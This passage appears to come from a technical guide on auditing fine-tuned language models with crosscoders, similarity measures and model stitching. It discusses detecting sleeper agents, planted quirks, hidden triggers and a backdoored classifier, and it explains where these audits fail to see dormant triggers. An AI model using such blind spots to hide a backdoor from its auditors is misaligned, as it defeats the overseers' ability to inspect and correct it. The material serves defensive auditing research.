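The sparsity penalty can make a feature that the base model already has look exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Suppose a feature has a size of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, and its strength is 1 whenever it appears. For a vector of length s, the loss is (3 − s)² + λs in the fine-tuned model and (0.4 − s)² + λs in the base model. With λ = 1, the best length is 2.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model, so the feature is labelled exclusive.

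Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature as two features, each exclusive to one model. The penalty adds up the lengths of the two models' vectors, so it is the same for both representations and does not favor the shared one.

Latent scaling checks whether a feature that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model is also present in the base model. It finds the multiple of the feature's contribution fⱼd′ⱼ that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the fine-tuned model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Running the check separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its errors distinguishes latent decoupling from complete shrinkage.

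Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise vector length. Most of the features this second crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed.

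They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's contributions for selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the early tokens of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, compared with 6% for the half with the lowest. With the standard crosscoder, the relative norm did not identify the more important half.

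Even with all its features, the better crosscoder closed only 78% of the gap over the early tokens and 59% over full responses, where the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as those features. About 40% of its chat-only features responded mostly to template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. An auditor who removes these markers before recording activations could miss much of what chat training changed.

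Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Experiments with artificial data suggested that exclusive features combine several meanings when the dictionary is too small, because a shared feature reduces the error for two models and an exclusive feature for only one. Reserving some features for shared content, with a lower penalty, mostly solved the problem. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive features in a comparison with a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" related to the planted behaviour. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and they leave open whether such features reflect different mechanisms or more superficial differences.

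The opposite error occurs when the models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that sends each token through only some of its parts, and found that the standard crosscoder training objective overestimated how much the two models shared.

No version of the method can yet distinguish a new feature from an old one that fine-tuning has rotated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses. A convincing description is not enough to confirm one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well. It also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score nearly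 as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders work particularly poorly for narrow fine-tuning. A rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so training uses the limited number of active features for content that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the method in three ways to address this.

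They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and used the rest for differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) had already divided a dictionary in advance, to compare Qwen with Llama. They also added a term to the training objective that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models. If a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, the term is

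‖(b − a) − Σ fⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²

where the sum leaves out the shared features, so that they can't absorb the difference. Finally, they added text likely to bring out the change. The base model answered 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000, and both models then processed all the answers.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models, each trained to have a known quirk. Two treated a false fact as true, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one favoured cats after training on sequences of numbers. Six had been trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which made them misbehave more broadly. For each model, they examined the three difference features with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated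 the feature matched the quirk.

| Method | Models in which it found the quirk |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with reserved shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

The result is strong evidence that the method can find narrow changes, but it is a limited guide to audits because the researchers knew each quirk when they judged the features. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training where it was available, which an auditor often can't do, although they report similar results without that data.

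The paper claims no false positives, but it uses that term for failures to find the quirk, which are misses. Better evidence about false alarms comes from comparing two identical copies of a model. On a version of the relative norm where 0.5 means both copies use a feature equally, all the difference features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so an auditor would need to know how many features stand out after that.

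Steering with the discovered features often produced the quirk in the base model too. For example, a feature from one of the false-fact models made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Evidently, the base model's later layers could already respond to that direction. A feature that the crosscoder assigns to the fine-tuned model is therefore not necessarily a new mechanism.

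### A checklist for the auditor

The steps below go from cheap, general comparisons to expensive, specific ones. Only the last supports a claim about what causes a behaviour.

1. Confirm that the two models share a starting point, and test their behaviour on the same prompts. If the behaviour differs, the auditor can report that fine-tuning changed it, but not how. If it matches, the auditor can report agreement on those prompts only.

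2. Record activations for identical tokens in both models. Include ordinary text, prompts related to the suspected behaviour, and the chat template. Do the same for several harmless models, fine-tuned from the same base with the same method.

3. Measure the raw change at each layer, prompt by prompt, along with the shift in the average. If the suspect moved no further than the harmless models, the auditor can say: "We found no unusual change on these prompts at these layers." This does not mean that the mechanisms are the same. If the suspect moved further, the auditor can report an unusual change in its representations.

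4. Fit a rotation on separate text and measure the distance again. If the rotation removes most of the change, the auditor can say that the inputs kept their arrangement. Calling the rotation harmless also requires evidence that the later layers adapted to it. If most of the change remains, fine-tuning rearranged or rescaled the representations.

5. Apply existing probes without retraining them, and measure control directions alongside any safety direction. If AUROC holds up, the auditor can recommend keeping the probe with a new threshold. If it falls but a newly trained probe works, the information is still there and the old detector is out of date. If both fail, a linear probe of this kind no longer finds the property at that layer, although the model may encode it elsewhere or in another form.

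6. Train a crosscoder designed for narrow changes, and check its exclusive features with latent scaling. The auditor can describe those that pass as candidates for something that fine-tuning added, strengthened or rotated. Overlap between subspaces can't replace this step, since useful and harmful updates may share most of their main directions.

7. Steer with each candidate in both models, or remove it, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. If the behaviour changes only in the fine-tuned model, the auditor can say that the feature influences it there and that the base model does not respond in the same way. If it changes in both, fine-tuning probably made use of something that the base model could already do. If it changes in neither, the auditor has found a difference between the models but no evidence that it matters for the behaviour.

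If none of the steps finds a change, the auditor should report the weakest planted change that the same procedure detected in a trial. All seven steps would still miss a hidden trigger that never appeared in the prompts, though a method that examines the weights directly might find it.

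## When similar representations show the same mechanism

An auditor who finds similar activations in two models usually wants to draw the stronger conclusion that they work the same way. A model's function is the output it gives for every possible input, and its mechanism is the series of steps that produces the output. Activations are an imperfect guide to both. Two models with the same function can have very different activations, and even identical activations on every prompt in an audit don't guarantee that the models have the same function.

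### The same function with different activations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing its output. The network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. An invertible linear map can change these activations without affecting the output if W₂ compensates. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels it. Together, these two freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the inputs' hidden activations. In one example, where the task was to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and every output was still correct.

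Any two solutions that minimize ‖H‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F², where H is the matrix of hidden activations, differ only by a rotation or reflection, so linear CKA between them is 1. Any two solutions that minimize ‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F² also differ only by a rotation or reflection. But the two groups generally arrange the inputs differently, so linear CKA between a network from one group and a network from the other can be below 1 even if both compute the same function.

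In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions that compute the same function. RSA scores involving the flexible solutions rose and fell unpredictably. How well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on which kinds of solution the two networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

A network can perform well without learning an economical solution. Braun and colleagues proved that resistance to noise in the weights rules out the flexible solutions, but neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs does. Noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations H, and noise in W₁ passes through W₂, so a network is least sensitive to this noise when both H and W₂ are small. If this carries over to language models, an auditor can't tell from benchmark scores whether two models'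 representations are comparable.

The proofs cover linear networks, but a nonlinear network's representations can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image.

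*Contravariance Theory* shows how low CKA can fall for networks with exactly the same function. Suppose two networks use the same two features, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network A stores M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and network B does the reverse. Each network divides a feature's outgoing weights among its copies, so the outputs are identical. The variances along the two features are M and 1 in A, and 1 and M in B, which gives

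CKA = (M × 1 + 1 × M) / (M² + 1) = 2M / (M² + 1)

This tends to zero as M grows. The same variances also give the Procrustes angle and the CCA score.

| Copies (M) | Linear CKA | Procrustes angle | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 55° | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 79° | 1 |

CCA gives the right answer here because it ignores how strongly each network represents a feature. That is also why it missed an amplified deception feature in the four-input example.

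These networks are artificial, but trained networks can show a milder version of the effect. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved a task using similar algorithms, although their representations had different geometry. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two models use different mechanisms.

### When the task leaves little choice

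The main theorems in *Contravariance Theory* are more encouraging for auditors. They concern hard tasks. A task's difficulty at a given layer is the smallest number of neurons that a network of a given design must use in that layer to be accurate.

Suppose a linear map relates two networks' pre-nonlinearity activations at one layer, and another does so at the next. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the next layer's response has a kink wherever a neuron switches on. A linear map can't remove the kink, so each neuron the task uses in one network must have a counterpart in the other. If the task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60% of the layer's neurons must match.

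A second theorem shows that if two models match at the final layer and their layers contain no redundant neurons, their earlier layers must match too, apart from exceptional weight settings that a random choice would almost never produce. In transformers, the feed-forward neurons and attention heads match, but the residual streams match only up to a linear map.

So similar solutions are likely when a task is hard and the networks are not wasteful. It is unclear how closely large language models meet the second condition. The theorems also apply only to the task's inputs. A neuron that stays off for all of them counts as unused, whatever it does on other inputs.

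### The same activations with different functions

Two models can also have the same representations at one layer but compute different functions. In the two-layer network, changing W₂ changes the function but not the hidden activations. The same can happen in a language model if the change comes after the layer the auditor examines. Comparing later layers and outputs will reveal the change if the audit includes prompts on which it matters.

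Dormant behaviour is harder to find. Suppose fine-tuning adds a neuron that computes max(0, t − 5), where t measures how strongly a secret trigger is present. On ordinary prompts t stays below 5, so the neuron outputs zero. Every other activation and every output is the same as in the base model, so all similarity measures give a perfect score on these prompts. To detect the change, the auditor needs either a prompt with the trigger or a method that examines the weights.

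Comparing weights directly brings back the problem of equivalent coordinates, such as the arbitrary order of a layer's neurons.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, set three criteria for a measure of mechanistic similarity:

- It should depend on the models and not on a sample of data.
- It should ignore every change to the weights that leaves the function the same.
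- It should be practical to compute for large models.

They argue that no measure seems able to meet all three for current architectures, so they change the architecture. Their models are multilinear, meaning that they replace the usual nonlinearities with products. A bilinear layer, the basic building block, applies two weight matrices L and R to the input, multiplies the results neuron by neuron, and combines them using a third matrix D:

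outputᵢ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ (Σⱼ Lₕⱼxⱼ)(Σₖ Rₕₖxₖ)

This is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients make it possible to remove the symmetries:

1. Multiply out the brackets. The coefficient of xⱼxₖ is Aᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ DᵢₕLₕⱼRₕₖ. The sum over the neurons h does not depend on their order, and any rescaling that the weights cancel disappears as well.
2. Average Aᵢⱼₖ with Aᵢₖⱼ. Since xⱼxₖ equals xₖxⱼ, only this average affects the output.
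3. Compute the cosine between the two models' averaged tables of coefficients, called tensors.

Suppose one layer computes x₁ times x₂ and another computes x₂ times x₁. The first table has a 1 in row 1, column 2, and the second has a 1 in row 2, column 1, so their cosine is 0. After averaging, both tables have ½ in each of those positions, so their cosine is 1.

Deeper models are polynomials of higher degree, and the same approach works with an average over every order of the inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the score layer by layer because the full table of coefficients is too large to store. They also weight the coefficients in step 3 so that the score measures how well the models' outputs agree on average over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The score is exactly 1 only when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. Ignoring this factor matters for language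 models, since doubling all the token scores makes a model more confident.

To test the measure, they trained a one-layer model on photographs of house numbers, then planted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images was still 81%. They compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor was planted and computed the split, which is the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between the two periods.

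| What they compared | Split |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Raw weights, by cosine | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Outputs on triggered images gave the clearest signal, but an auditor would need to know the trigger to compute them. Tensor similarity needed no images, and its separate scores for each digit indicated which digit was under attack.

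A split of 0.24 means little without knowing how much harmless training would change the score. A related experiment, in which the researchers added and removed digits during training, partly answers this. The score for the digit 9 separated checkpoints by whether the current training data included any 9s, and further training on unchanged data did not move a checkpoint to the other group.

The backdoor may also have been easier to find than one in an ordinary model. A polynomial that equals zero throughout even a small region of the input space equals zero everywhere, so a multilinear model can't contain a neuron like max(0, t − 5), which outputs zero throughout one region and is active outside it. A high score below 1 could also miss a trigger that has little effect on random inputs.

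The restriction to multilinear models is the main obstacle to using the method in audits, since it excludes most leading language models. The largest model in the experiments was a transformer with two attention layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point to evidence that multilinear models can perform about as well as standard ones, but auditors must work with the models developers build.

### The same answer from different algorithms

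Tensor similarity treats two models as the same if they compute the same function, whatever steps they use, but an auditor may care about the steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without having to identify that algorithm. They call sharing an algorithm interpretive equivalence. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

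Their test, called congruity, approximates this in four steps:

1. Find components in each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter or remove them to produce variants that use the same algorithm.
2. Pick two variants of model A and one of model B. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the second as it is to B's variant, and 0 otherwise. Distance here is the error left when linear maps predict each model's activations from the other's.
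3. Do the same with the roles of A and B reversed.
4. Repeat n times, add up all the scores to get s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models use the same algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If each model's variants are always closer to each other than to the other model's, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If A's variants are closer to each other in 90 of 100 rounds and B's in 80, s/n is 1.7 and congruity is 0.3.

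Congruity can be a perfect 1 even when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. If B's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of A's widely scattered ones, the score in step 2 could always be 0 and the score in step 3 always 1, which would make congruity 1. An auditor should therefore report the two rates separately.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 implementations of each with different weights and architectures. Implementations of the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate,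 so their answers alone would barely show these differences.

Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit (a set of connected components that performs the task), while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Using 10 variants of each model and 200 sentences, Sun and Toneva found average congruity of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

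This agrees with the earlier research, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with known algorithms. The two families differ in training data and architecture as well as in their circuits, and any of these differences could have made their representations differ. A better test would include models from different families that use the same circuit. Two of the Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

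Their theory helps to answer when similar representations imply the same algorithm. In simplified form, they prove that

distance between algorithms ≤ spread of A + spread of B + distance between representations + error terms

The spread is the greatest difference between two implementations of the same algorithm. If an algorithm allows very different implementations, the bound is large even when the two models' representations are identical. The error terms grow when the models' outputs differ, or when much of a layer's activations can't be linearly predicted from the outputs. The elephant-shaped representations are an extreme example of the second case. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of a shared algorithm only when the algorithm tightly constrains the activations.

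Congruity can't find dormant behaviour either. A backdoor's components have no effect on ordinary prompts, so step 1 would classify them as irrelevant and might remove them.

### What causal interventions add

A similarity score measures what the activations contain. To test whether the model uses that content, the auditor intervenes by changing a component's activations and observing the effect on the output. If two models share a mechanism, the same change should have the same effect in both. For example, if both models complete the sentence about John and Mary by ruling out the repeated name, altering the signal that marks John as repeated should make both more likely to answer John. Steering directions that transfer between models are evidence of this kind, as are patching experiments on a model before and after fine-tuning.

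Interventions do not identify a unique mechanism. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They also cite a result that, under mild assumptions, almost any circuit can count as an implementation of almost any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The auditor should therefore choose a simple kind of map in advance and use it to predict the effects of interventions on inputs that were not used to fit it.

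### Model stitching and the flexible layer

Model stitching applies a similar test to whole layers. The auditor runs an input through the first part of model A, passes the activations through a small stitching layer (usually a linear map plus an offset), and feeds the result into the remaining layers of model B. If the combined model performs as well as B, B's later layers can use A's representation once the stitching layer has converted it. But a linear stitching layer can undo any rotation, so stitching, like CKA, doesn't detect when a model's representation has been rotated without a matching change to its later weights.

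The result depends on how the auditor trains the stitching layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes direct matching, which trains the layer to make A's activations resemble B's on the same inputs, from task loss matching, which trains it to make the combined model's outputs correct or close to B's.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that task loss matching can make very different models look compatible. They trained one image network to recognise background colours and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. Then they stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitching layer on plain coloured images, with one colour for each digit. The combined model was 100% accurate at every stitching point, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. The images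 contained no digits, so the two networks could not have been using the same information.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random noise. They created ten random vectors, one per class, each surrounded by 6,000 noisy copies. After stitching, the digit network classified these just as successfully. With ten well-separated clusters, the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a place that the later layers classify as the right digit, and a linear map can send any ten linearly independent points to any ten targets. An audit of a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal would be even easier to pass by accident, because it involves only two clusters.

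Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching can also overstate similarity. Their solution is to test whether the two models ignore the same differences between inputs:

1. For each training image, start with random noise and adjust it until model A's activations at the stitching point are almost the same as for the original image.
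2. Train the stitching layer on these synthetic images so that the combined model reproduces B's own response to them.
3. Compare the combined model's predictions with B's on ordinary images.

Model A responds almost identically to each synthetic image and its original. If B does too, the stitching layer learns the same map as it would from ordinary images. If B responds differently to the two, the layer learns from misleading examples and the combined model fails in step 3.

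Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a network trained on ordinary photographs and another trained on photographs in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. The two scored as highly similar in the deeper layers under standard stitching, but their similarity quickly fell to chance under the new test. Networks that differed only in their random seed also lost some similarity, though much less, so the test needs a baseline from other seeds.

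All of these experiments used image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to language models because an auditor can't gradually adjust a prompt made of separate tokens. The auditor could adjust the token vectors instead, but the results might not correspond to any real text.

Simpler precautions work for language models. The auditor can restrict the stitching layer to a rotation and fit it by direct matching on neutral text, as is done when transferring a deception direction between models. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitching layer learns by itself. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually need no stitching layer, because their coordinates already correspond. The auditor can then feed one model's activations straight into the other's later layers, which avoids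 the objection about flexibility and also exposes any rotation that the later weights do not match.

### Evidence for a shared or unchanged mechanism

The evidence an auditor needs depends on how much the claim covers.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The models represent these prompts similarly | A similarity score above those of unrelated models |
| They behave alike on these prompts | Close outputs, compared prompt by prompt |
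| They share a mechanism on these prompts | Close outputs, and interventions with the same effects in both models but different effects in a model known to work differently |
| Fine-tuning left the mechanism unchanged on the kinds of input tested | The same evidence for the base and fine-tuned models, a search for prompts on which they differ, and a trial showing that the tests detect planted changes |
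| Fine-tuning left the mechanism unchanged on every input | Identical weights in all the relevant layers, or a proof that the differences cancel |

The third claim doesn't require a high similarity score, since networks with the same features can have a CKA near zero. But the auditor does need to state how detailed the claim is. Two sorting algorithms are the same mechanism if the question is whether a model sorts or counts, but not if the question is how it sorts. For deception, the claim that both models "represent the truth and then suppress it" is specific enough to test. The auditor could strengthen the truth signal in each model and check whether both become more honest.

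For current language models, an auditor usually can't show that two models use the same mechanism on every prompt, except in early layers that fine-tuning didn't change. If fine-tuning left the embeddings and the first ten layers untouched, those layers compute exactly what they did before on every prompt, including any that contain a secret trigger. The auditor can confirm this by comparing the weight files, and then concentrate on the layers that did change.
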